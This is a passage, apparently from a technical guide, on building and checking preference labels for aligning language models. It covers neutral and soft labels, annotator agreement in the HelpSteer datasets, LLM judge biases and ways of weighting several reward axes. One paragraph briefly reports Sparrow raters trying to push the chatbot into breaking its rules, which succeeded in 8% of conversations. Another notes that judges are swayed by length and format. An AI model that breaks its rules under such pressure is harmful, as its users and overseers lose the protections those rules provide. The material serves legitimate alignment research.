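Mushkani and colleagues note that comfort and invitingness also had more training labels, and suggest that more data might improve the other criteria. But visibility could explain both facts. Anyone can see a bench, so people would give comfort more definite labels during training and notice any improvement in it more easily during the test. Training on equal numbers of labels for each criterion would help separate the two explanations.

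Most participants leaned towards the tuned model, but two who joined after the criteria workshops showed no clear preference. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people less involved in defining the criteria may perceive the results differently. Two people are too few to establish this, and participants who had worked on the project longer may also have been more inclined to see an improvement.

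### Why people choose neutral

The middle of the slider had at least two meanings in LIVS, since participants were told they could choose it when neither image fitted the criterion or when both fitted equally well. They were also told to judge the space itself and ignore any people in the image, even though the paper defines diversity partly as the representation of different demographic groups. These instructions may therefore have caused some of the neutral answers on diversity.

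Images made from the residents' prompts received fewer neutral answers than images made from GPT-4o's, perhaps because the residents' prompts were more specific and produced more distinct images.

Mushkani examines whether poor images or a lack of contrast could explain the neutral answers. These answers were more common when two images looked alike or were of low quality, but for inclusivity and diversity they remained common even when the images were clear and different. Mushkani takes this as a sign that people contest these values. It could equally mean that a still image doesn't show what makes a place inclusive, which Mushkani also mentions. If residents held firmly opposed views, one would expect more definite answers in both directions than neutral ones.

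Disagreement about safety is more likely to reflect a real difference in position. Some prompts about safety produced images with police or security guards in them. Mushkani observes that this changes what safety means for groups that the police treat differently. Two residents could give definite but opposite answers about such an image.

### What neutral labels can teach a model

The LIVS training did not use neutral comparisons, although they can be informative. A builder can treat a neutral label as half a vote for each response. If Δ is the reward gap between the two responses, the loss for that pair is

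loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0, so the pair trains the reward model to give the two responses equal scores.

The question about what "BCE" stands for has a neutral label for breadth. If one answer were much longer than the other, a reward model that uses length as a proxy for breadth might score the longer answer one point higher, which would raise the loss to 0.81. Training on many such pairs would reduce the weight on length. Without neutral pairs, the dataset contains only pairs where somebody saw a difference in breadth, so it provides less evidence about which features don't matter.

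Counting a neutral judgment as half a vote for each response works only if neutral means that the responses are equal on the axis or that the axis doesn't apply. A judge who can't tell which response is better may be missing a real difference, and splitting the vote would train the model to ignore it. A "can't tell" option would let the dataset's builder leave those judgments out.

Dropping neutral judgments can also favour the criteria that are easiest to judge. For example, a participant in a LIVS comparison might prefer the left image for comfort and be neutral on inclusivity and diversity. If neutral judgments don't count, the left image wins on comfort alone. If this happened over thousands of comparisons, the model would learn mostly about comfort, although participants ranked inclusivity and diversity among their six most important criteria.

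### Ten judges, six votes to four

The ten teachers who compared the famine answers can also show how the choice of label affects training. Call the broad answer A and the narrow one B, and let p be the share of votes for A. The loss for the pair is

loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

For any p between 0 and 1, the gap Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) minimises it. Suppose five of the teachers teach world history and vote 4 to 1 for A, while the other five teach Indian history and vote 3 to 2 for B.

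| Label | Value of p | Best reward gap | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| Soft | 0.6 | 0.41 | 60% |
| World history teachers | 0.8 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Indian history teachers | 0.4 | −0.41 | 40% |

The majority label is the same for a vote of 6 to 4 as for a unanimous one. When a reward model is trained on that label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between its scores for the two responses grows, so only the other pairs in the dataset or an early end to training will keep the gap small. If most of the dataset's votes are this close, the reward model will be far more confident than the teachers who voted were.

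A soft label preserves the closeness of the vote. Storing all ten votes as separate preference pairs has the same effect, because six pairs with A as the winner and four with B give the same average loss. After training on a soft label of 0.6, the tutor may still give broad answers much more than 60% of the time. The label corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, which multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5^(1/β). If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model will choose A over B 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

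The soft label also doesn't show why the teachers split. A label of 0.6 could come from ten teachers with no strong opinion or from two groups with firm, opposite views. Ten coin tosses give a split of 6 to 4 or wider about three-quarters of the time, so the builder would need more votes, or a pattern across many pairs, to conclude that teachers favour A.

Separate group labels let a model give different groups different answers if the prompt identifies the group or the builder trains a model for each. If a single model is trained on prompts that don't identify the group, the labels of 0.8 and 0.4 average to 0.6, the same training target as the soft label.

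Group labels from a single pair are even less reliable. If someone split these ten teachers at random into two groups of five, A's six votes would divide unevenly between the groups 52% of the time. A builder should therefore check that a difference between groups appears across many pairs before training on it.

### An experiment on ratings and disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how several of these choices affect text models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts related to gender. People rated each response on five dimensions chosen by the researchers: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with about three people rating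 each pair. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some bad ones.

Raters gave different scores to the same response in 85.3% of cases, including small differences such as "agree" versus "strongly agree". Some disagreement followed social groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. (These two percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the ratings themselves.) People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so knowing a person's group is a poor substitute for asking them. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

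The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' outputs. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, but these differences don't show that one group's ratings are better, because the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and conservative raters might have scored the same outputs differently on emotional awareness.

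Ali and colleagues tested ways of handling disagreement by training models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings. The table gives the average change in toxicity relative to the models without fine-tuning, so a more negative number means a greater reduction.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
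| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting. Part of this advantage may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but at most 1,761 majority ratings. Raters disagreed in roughly 85% of cases, so the version that kept only unanimous ratings would have had about 260 responses, which may explain most of its poor result.

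Averaging did much better than using the first rater's rating, and this comparison is more convincing because both methods use one rating per response. If three people rate a response's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects that one person found the response highly toxic. Keeping that information could be particularly useful when the aim is to reduce toxicity, and might help less on an axis such as geographic breadth.

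The experiment by Ali and colleagues supports the claim that averaging or keeping all the ratings reduces toxicity better than majority voting. This is narrower than their conclusion that inclusive methods improve safety. Every version trained the model towards the single goal of lower toxicity, and none gave different answers to people with different positions.

Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a binary one. The researchers created the coarser scales from the five-point ratings and left neutral ratings out of the binary version. Its weaker result could come from the coarser scale, the missing data or both.

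They also compared DPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to a prompt and rewards each relative to the others. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159 with DPO and 0.020 with GRPO, and raised emotional awareness by 0.084 with DPO and 0.029 with GRPO. Lambert's textbook describes reinforcement learning as slightly better than DPO in several comparisons, so the large gap here may reflect this dataset and these settings more than the methods in general.

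### Keeping each person's judgments

A builder who stores individual judgments can choose later between majority, soft and group labels. For example, PRISM, the public dataset from which Ghate and colleagues took their questions, keeps people's individual feedback and links it to details such as age, gender and nationality.

Individual records also let the builder correct for an unbalanced group of judges. Suppose that eight of the ten teachers taught world history and voted 6 to 2 for A, while the two Indian history teachers both chose B. The total is still 6 to 4 for A. If half of the tutor's users study Indian history, the builder might give each group equal weight. A's share would then be (0.75 + 0) / 2, or 0.375, and B would win. But two teachers would carry half the weight, so it would be better to recruit more Indian history teachers.

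Traits such as gender and nationality stay the same for every pair a person judges, but their relevance can change from one text to the next. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Label from Somewhere* with a method they call reflexive annotating, in which people consider how their background and social position affect each judgment. Thirty crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with the relevant parts of their identity, and explained why.

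One Black woman linked her judgment of the job advertisement to her gender and her judgment of the beauty advertisement to her ethnicity. A dataset that recorded only her demographic details would not show this change. Two other women reacted in opposite ways to a line in the beauty advertisement that promised "flawless fairness". One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other felt it called her imperfect. Clearer guidelines might not lead them to the same rating, because both seemed to understand the line but differed in what it meant to them personally.

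Some people also changed their minds. One worker called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. A dataset builder who had recorded only her first answer might have mistaken an oversight for a firm position. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often people would have changed their minds after just rereading the text.

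Reflection can burden the people who do it. In follow-up interviews with five of the workers, one spoke of painful childhood memories and another of guilt about her advantages as a white woman. One was reluctant to share personal information until she was reassured about how it would be used. Other workers wrote very little, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice not to put in more effort. In a school with a dozen teachers, a few personal details could identify a judge, so a builder would need a good reason to collect them.

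The method is also slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts and earned £9 an hour. At that rate, three judgments on each of 5,000 pairs would take about 4,000 hours and cost £36,000. Arzberger and colleagues did not design the method to produce preference data for training, and it seems better suited to a sample of pairs on which judges disagree.

For such a sample, the written explanations may be more useful than the identity tags. One worker wrote mainly that the beauty advertisement might make people on low incomes feel excluded, but she tagged the passage only with her gender. A dataset builder who sorted the judgments by tag would have missed her point about income.

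## Testing whether the labels measure the axis

A written explanation can show what a judge meant by one label. A dataset builder also needs to know whether thousands of labels, taken together, measure the axis that stakeholders defined. Four tests help to answer this:

1. Agreement: do different judges give the same label to the same pair?
2. Tracking: do the labels follow the attribute that the labelling rule describes?
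3. Separation: do they differ from labels for related qualities, such as length or overall quality?
4. Recognition: do the people who defined the axis find their meaning in the labels?

Labels can pass the agreement test and fail the other three. Suppose five judges compare 100 pairs of answers on geographic breadth, and all five always choose the longer answer. They agree on every pair. The longer answer is also the broader one in 70 pairs, so the labels are right in those 70 and wrong in the other 30, while guessing would get about 50 right. The labels match length in every pair. The teachers who defined breadth would not expect a padded account of Gutenberg's workshop to be labeled broader than a short answer about China, Korea and Germany.

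Adding judges with the same habit wouldn't help, and quality control could make the labels worse. A sixth judge who followed the rule would disagree with the others on 30 pairs, so a project that drops judges with low agreement would drop the only one who measured breadth.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs that two judges label the same way. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. In an invented example, two judges decide whether the Wrong Premise axis applies to each of 100 pairs for a history tutor. It rarely does, because few questions to the tutor contain a false premise.

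| | Judge 2: applies | Judge 2: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: applies | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge 1: neutral | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The judges agree on 90 pairs, but 89 of those are neutral. They agree on one of the 11 pairs where at least one judge saw a false premise.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

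κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement, p_e, is how often the judges would agree if each said "applies" to 6% of pairs at random. Both would say "applies" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of pairs and "neutral" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4%, so p_e is about 88.7%. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. If each judge had used the two labels equally often, p_e would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

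Precision is how often a label is correct when a judge gives it. Measuring it requires a reference, such as the labels of the people who defined the axis. If Judge 2 were one of those people, Judge 1's precision for "applies" would be one in six, or 17%. Judge 1 would also have missed five of the six false premises, which precision doesn't count. The 38% that Arora and colleagues found for empathy is also a precision figure.

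### Agreement in the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's three HelpSteer datasets show how repeated annotation works on a large scale. NVIDIA's researchers, rather than the models' intended users, chose the attributes. *HelpSteer* justifies correctness and coherence as necessary for trust, complexity by people's tendency to trust experts, and verbosity by earlier studies that had linked it to human preferences. The fifth attribute is overall helpfulness. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses after a training course that ended with a test on 35 examples.

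Only one annotator rated each response in that first dataset, so its ratings can't show how well people agree. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) assigned at least three annotators to each response, and two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa that counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

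| Attribute | What annotators rated | Kappa at first | Final kappa | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | 0.465 | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | Whether it is accurate and includes everything required | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear and consistent | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | How difficult its language is | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
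| Verbosity | How much it says beyond the point | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Coherence's low kappa may partly have the same cause as Wrong Premise's. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses scored near the top and chance agreement was high. Annotators may also have interpreted the attribute differently from one another, since the researchers had to clarify whether coherence covers earlier turns in a conversation.

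Clarifying the guidelines was one of several changes that raised agreement. The project also kept only the three annotations closest to one another for each response, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Wang and colleagues dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness but only from 0.416 to 0.427 for complexity. Removing responses with conflicting helpfulness ratings therefore does little to improve agreement on an axis that is nearly unrelated to helpfulness.

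Correctness ratings may be hard to separate from helpfulness ratings. The two correlate at 0.94, while agreement between two people rating correctness has a kappa of only 0.79. The comparison is rough, because the figures are different statistics and the same annotators rated both attributes. Still, it gives some reason to suspect that annotators formed one overall impression and used it for both ratings. The high correlation could also mean that accurate, complete answers really are more helpful. To find out which explanation is right, a builder would need responses that are strong on one attribute and weak on the other, such as a complete and accurate answer that is too technical for the pupil who asked.

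The complexity attribute in *HelpSteer* shows how labels can fail to measure what they are meant to. The main text defines complexity as intellectual depth, meaning how much expertise someone would need to write the response, but the annotators' instructions described vocabulary and sentence structure. A plainly worded explanation of why historians distrust a famous source could score high on depth and low on vocabulary. Annotators could agree perfectly about vocabulary without measuring depth.

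### When filtering produces the agreement

The later HelpSteer datasets also include direct comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators which of two responses was better and by how much. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three closest answers for each pair and removed pairs on which even those three were far apart. Excluding pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for its 40,476 comparisons, also after filtering.

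Keeping only the closest answers raises agreement even when judges answer at random. If five judges each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three will choose the same response, so the three closest answers always agree and kappa is 1. The effect is weaker on the six-level scale in these datasets, but filtering still raises kappa. Kappa computed before filtering is therefore a better guide to how clear the rule was than filtered kappa, which describes only the labels that were kept.

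Instructions can also make annotators agree about the wrong attribute. Neither preference dataset allowed ties, and the guidelines for both told annotators to prefer the shorter of two responses that seemed equally good. This rule sensibly discourages padding in a dataset about overall quality. In a dataset about breadth, it would make the label for every pair that seemed equally broad measure brevity instead, and annotators would agree on those labels almost perfectly.

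Shared training may have a similar effect. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators from one company mostly judged one response "better", while annotators from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better" or disagreed about the winner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Before relying on a high kappa, a builder could check whether judges from different companies or schools agree as well as judges from the same one.

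### What the written reasons show

Annotators for both preference datasets wrote a short reason for each choice, which gives a builder another way to check whether the labels measure the axis. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on the choice, but 31.2% of the reasons contain a word from the researchers' list for verbosity. Annotators may still have followed the guidelines, because the list includes "detailed" and "thorough", which can describe a more complete answer.

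Word counts can also be unreliable. For the HelpSteer2 comparisons, Wang and colleagues found words about verbosity in 4.0% of the reasons, but a language model classified 23.6% as discussing it. The later HelpSteer3 paper reports that the same list of words matched 46.5% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and doesn't explain the difference. A builder who wants to know how often judges cited length should read a sample of the reasons.

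Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, go further and argue that the reason for a preference can't be determined from the preference alone. Their example, from HelpSteer2, is ambiguous in the same way as the two answers about the First World War, but it comes with the annotator's explanation. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the assistant says it doesn't speak whatever language that is and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it names the two unfamiliar words and asks what they mean.

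The annotator preferred the longer response and gave tone as the reason, writing that the shorter reply seemed "a little snarky" and its request for English dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might instead conclude that people want more detail, and training on that principle would reward long answers, including rude ones.

A labelling rule reduces this uncertainty because the judge knows in advance which difference matters, but some uncertainty remains, as the five judges who rewarded length show. A judge's stated reason also isn't always the real one, since people can choose quickly and explain the choice afterwards. Reasons are most useful for finding suspicious labels, which the builder can then test with new pairs.

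### Turning reasons into principles

Bell and colleagues based a method called Grounded Constitutional AI on their argument. It produces a constitution, a list of written principles for a model, from the reasons that HelpSteer2 annotators gave for individual choices and from general statements in the PRISM survey. In those statements, people described how AI should behave before they used the models in the study.

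For the annotators' reasons, the method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle.
2. Software converts the principles to numerical vectors and groups those with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each group.
4. A language model applies each summary to the original comparisons, choosing the response that fits it better or abstaining if it isn't relevant. Principles that predict the annotators' choices well get high scores.

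The score is the number of correct predictions divided by nine more than the number of relevant comparisons. A principle that predicts 90 of 100 relevant comparisons correctly scores 90/109, or 0.83, while one that predicts all nine of its relevant comparisons correctly scores only 9/18, or 0.5. The formula makes it less likely that a principle scores high by luck on a few comparisons, but it would also lower the score of an axis such as Wrong Premise, which matters a great deal on a few questions.

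The survey statements don't come with choices to predict. A language model splits each statement into separate principles, and the grouping method is meant to preserve minority concerns. The groups whose principles are closest in meaning rank highest. Half of the principles in the final constitution come from each source.

Bell and colleagues compared the method with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model guesses principles from the preferences alone. They generated ten principles with each method and showed the two lists to 51 people. The table gives the number of people who favoured each list.

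| Question | Grounded | Inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

These results don't show that written reasons produced the better list. Only the grounded method used the survey statements, and fairness appears in 11.5% of those, compared with 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Every participant comment that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list. A better test would apply one method to the same comparisons with and without the reasons.

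The lists weakly support the argument. Five of the ten principles from the inverse method call for detail, elaboration or a comprehensive answer, the kind of guess that the nonsense-word example shows is a risk. However, when another 50 people rated principles from both lists individually, those from the inverse method scored slightly higher on all nine measures, mostly within the margin of error. The advantage of the grounded list therefore seems to come from the combination of principles, not from better individual ones.

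Bell and colleagues also trained a small Mistral model on each list. The two models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on a general knowledge test, and 42.3% and 42.7% on a test of social bias, so the choice of list hardly affected either score. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the grounded list and 37% of responses from the other model.

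### Returning the labels to the authors of the axis

Software assigns the scores in Grounded Constitutional AI, so they are not votes. Bell and colleagues point out that stakeholders never see the principles being scored, and say developers should check with them before training a model. Developers should also check the labels with stakeholders before training.

CALMA's participants already rate the group's definitions, and a builder could ask them to rate labels too. Each participant would see two answers with the winner marked and say whether the label matches what they meant by the axis. The builder should reverse some of the labels without telling participants which. If participants accept 18 of 20 unchanged labels but also 15 of 20 reversed ones, their approval is weak evidence that the labels match the axis.

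Participants may also reject labels that follow the written rule. In that case the rule is wrong, so the builder should revise it and have the affected pairs relabelled.

### Checking an LLM judge

An LLM judge gives the same answer far more consistently than a group of teachers would, so agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that the judge measures the axis. The builder also needs to compare its labels with people's. The stakeholders who defined the axis can label some pairs for this comparison, and the builder keeps those pairs out of the judge's instructions and examples. If the builder changes the instructions after seeing the results, the next test needs new pairs.

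A public benchmark can't replace this testing. Wang and colleagues note that the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, a popular test for reward models and judges. But in its mathematics questions, preferred and rejected answers used different formats, so a model could pick the preferred answer by format alone. GPT-4 had also supplied some of the labels counted as correct, which favoured models trained on its judgments. On RM-Bench, a harder test that addresses some of these problems, the best earlier model scored 70.1%.

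The judge should see every pair in both orders. Human annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The difference is small and may exist only because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a 2023 study that found position bias of between 25% and 75% in GPT-4 and Claude. Those models are long out of date, so the builder should test a current judge rather than estimate its bias from these figures. If swapping the answers changes the verdict, the builder should treat it as "can't tell", not as neutral, and set the pair aside.

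Style is the better-documented problem in recent models. In 2025 tests by Ghate and colleagues, style outweighed users' values when the two conflicted. The builder should therefore report results separately for pairs matched on length. The figures below are invented.

| Held-out pairs | Number | Judge agrees with authors |
|---|---|---|
| Broader answer is longer | 120 | 114 (95%) |
| Answers have the same length | 50 | 31 (62%) |
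| Broader answer is shorter | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 154 (77%) |

The overall figure of 77% is misleading because the judge is mostly measuring length. On the matched pairs, the figure is 62%, plus or minus about 13 points, so the judge may be doing no better than chance. The builder should also compare these figures with how often the authors agree with each other. If two authors choose the same answer in only 80% of pairs, no judge can match both of them much more often than that.

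A judge may also favour its own writing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. Taking both answers in a pair from the same model largely avoids this problem.

### The A/B comparison that CALMA proposes

All of these checks concern the labels. To find out whether the labels improve a model, a builder could run the A/B test that Soni and colleagues proposed but did not carry out. The builder would train one model on preferences along the CALMA axes and another on a traditional dataset, then have people from the same demographic group compare them.

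For the history tutor, teachers and pupils could ask their own questions and receive an answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which is which. They should say which answer they prefer and also which is better on the axis, because a preference alone would again leave the reason unclear. The question about the axis should include a neutral option, since about half the test answers in LIVS were neutral. The two models should start from the same point and be trained on the same amount of data. Otherwise, the CALMA model could win because it had better or more plentiful examples.

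For this test, as for checking the labelling rule, teachers who missed the meetings would be more independent than the participants who defined the axes. Sharing a nationality with the original group wouldn't be enough, because an Indian software engineer and an Indian history teacher may need different things from a tutor.

The test would need about 385 independent comparisons to estimate a preference rate to within five percentage points. Twelve teachers could reach that number by judging 32 pairs each, but one teacher's judgments tend to resemble each other, so recruiting more teachers and giving each of them fewer pairs would be better.

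## Training on several axes with RLHF and DPO

A school may have sound labels for several axes but only one tutor to train, and the best answer to a question on one axis will sometimes differ from the best on another. Suppose a twelve-year-old asks what caused the Bengal famine of 1943. One answer covers Bengal, Burma and London in difficult language, and another covers only Bengal in plain words. The first is better on Geographic Breadth and the second on Comprehension Level. How the developer combines the datasets determines which answer training favours.

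### From several datasets to one training signal

The developer can train a separate reward model on each axis-specific dataset. This makes it easy to replace the reward model for one axis, or to change how much an axis counts, without collecting new labels. But each model has to score every response during training. A single model with several outputs uses less compute. The axes share most of its layers, and each axis has its own final layer that produces a score.

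A reward model can also take the rule as text input. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built such a model for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules, including one against threatening statements, after consulting published work on harmful language. Each human rater received one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train the model to estimate the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a given conversation. One model could therefore cover all the rules, while a separate reward model scored people's overall preferences.

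When raters tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training did not help with some of the rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that one reason is that they had collected less data for these rules. A model that takes rules as text input may still need training examples for each rule.

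*RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that ranks responses by a principle written in ordinary language. It is trained on rankings under many principles, which is meant to help it follow new ones. With such a model, a school could add an axis by writing a rule, but it would still need some labelled pairs to check that the model applies the rule as the school's teachers do.

DPO has no reward models to combine. The simplest option is to pool the pairs from all the datasets and train on them together.

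### How weights pick a winner

Developers who have a score for each axis usually add the scores:

R(x, y) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

Here rᵢ is the score on axis i, and wᵢ is the weight of that axis. The scores below are invented.

| Answer about the famine | Breadth | Comprehension | R with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | R with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three places, difficult language | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
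| B: Bengal only, plain words | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A leads by 1.5 on breadth and B leads by 1.0 on comprehension, so A wins when the two axes have equal weight. They tie when breadth has a weight of 0.4 and comprehension 0.6, and B wins when the weights are 0.3 and 0.7.

A weighted sum lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. This is reasonable for breadth and comprehension, but less so for Wrong Premise, because breadth can't make up for agreeing with a false claim, such as that Napoleon won at Waterloo.

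Multiplying the scores makes a serious fault harder to offset. To choose among draft answers, Sparrow used the geometric mean of the probabilities that a draft followed each rule. With two rules, a draft that certainly follows one and has a 0.01 probability of following the other scores 0.1. With 23 rules, a draft that certainly follows 22 and has a 0.01 probability of following the last scores 0.82, so a long list of rules dilutes a fault even when the scores are multiplied.

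### Putting the scores on one scale

Weights work as intended only if the scores are on comparable scales. If the breadth scores in the example were ten times as large, A would win whenever the weight on breadth was above about 0.06, rather than above 0.4.

Reward models for different axes can easily end up on different scales. Suppose judges choose the same winner 95% of the time on Source but only 60% of the time on Cultural Context. The best-fitting reward gaps are ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94 and ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41. If the rewards are combined with equal weights, a typical difference in sources counts about seven times as much as one in cultural context, only because judges find sources easier to compare.

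The usual remedy is to subtract the average from each score and divide by the standard deviation. Glaese and colleagues did this separately for the preference and rule scores before adding them, because their ranges differed. GRPO also standardises rewards within each group of responses, but normally after adding them. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about converting musical scores into programs, points out that a reward with a wide spread can then dominate the total even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

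*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward before adding them together. For example, two responses might each score 0 or 1 on two axes. If one response wins on one axis and they tie at 0 on the other, the totals are 1 and 0, which GRPO converts to 0.71 and −0.71. If it wins on both axes, the totals are 2 and 0, but GRPO still gives 0.71 and −0.71. GDPO gives 1.41 and −1.41 for the double win, so a response that is better on both axes has a stronger effect on training.

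However, equal scales don't guarantee a better ranking. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges that score responses against several written criteria. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. If two equally weighted criteria have gains of 20 and 5, the first has four times the influence of the second.

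The researchers used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the total reward then put a whole group of responses in the right order less often. The share fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also enlarges the judge's errors. An error of 2 points becomes 0.1 on a criterion with a gain of 20, but 0.4 on one with a gain of 5.

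Fan and colleagues instead estimate a typical low and a typical high score within each group of responses and cut off scores beyond them. This limits how much one extreme score can affect the ranking, and the method ranked responses better than the others they tested. Those tests treated a ranking as correct when responses that met more criteria came higher, so every criterion counted equally. The results don't show how well the method would preserve unequal weights chosen by stakeholders.

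### What pooled DPO does with a conflict

In pooled DPO, the breadth dataset marks A as the winner and the comprehension dataset marks B, which has the same effect as a split vote among judges. Suppose the pool contains 3,000 conflicts like this one with a breadth label and 1,000 with a comprehension label. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25), or 1.10, in favour of the broad answers. If the school then buys 5,000 more comprehension labels for these conflicts, the plain answers have 6,000 of the 9,000 labels, and the gap becomes 0.69 in their favour. The tutor's behaviour changes even though no teacher has changed their mind about which axis matters more.

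The number of pairs for each axis depends mainly on how often the axis applies and how cheap it is to label. In Arora and colleagues' relabelled data, empathy had more than 18 times as many pairs as justice, though nobody had chosen that ratio to reflect their relative importance.

Experiments on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with public training data, suggest that opposing examples do offset each other. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tracks how the model's values changed during training. A longer account of the work, *where do llm values come from*, reports that applying DPO to only the half of a preference dataset that agreed with the dataset's overall effect moved the model's values further in that direction than using the full dataset did. Training on only the opposing half had a weaker effect, so the result depends on more than the balance of the pairs.

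A developer can correct for dataset size by sampling the same number of pairs from each axis, or by weighting the losses:

loss = Σ (wᵢ / nᵢ) × (total DPO loss on the nᵢ pairs for axis i)

Another option is to score both responses in every pair on all the axes, calculate R for each response, and mark the one with the higher R as the winner. DPO then trains on one label per pair. Both options require someone to choose the weights.

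### Who sets the weights

An axis specification doesn't include a weight. CALMA's participants ranked their axes, but a ranking often doesn't determine which option wins. If teachers rank comprehension above breadth, the weight on breadth must be below 0.5. In the famine example, A wins if that weight is between 0.4 and 0.5, and B wins if it is below 0.4.

Fan and colleagues report that in current systems, designers may set the weights, or a program may learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations between criteria, or adjust them during training. When a program learns the weights from overall preferences, the decision passes to whoever labelled those preferences. When it derives them from correlations, it is hard to say that anyone chose them. Shan and Shao warn that the way a system combines criteria can conceal whose values dominate. They recommend involving stakeholders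 in defining the criteria and giving people formal ways to contest and revise them.

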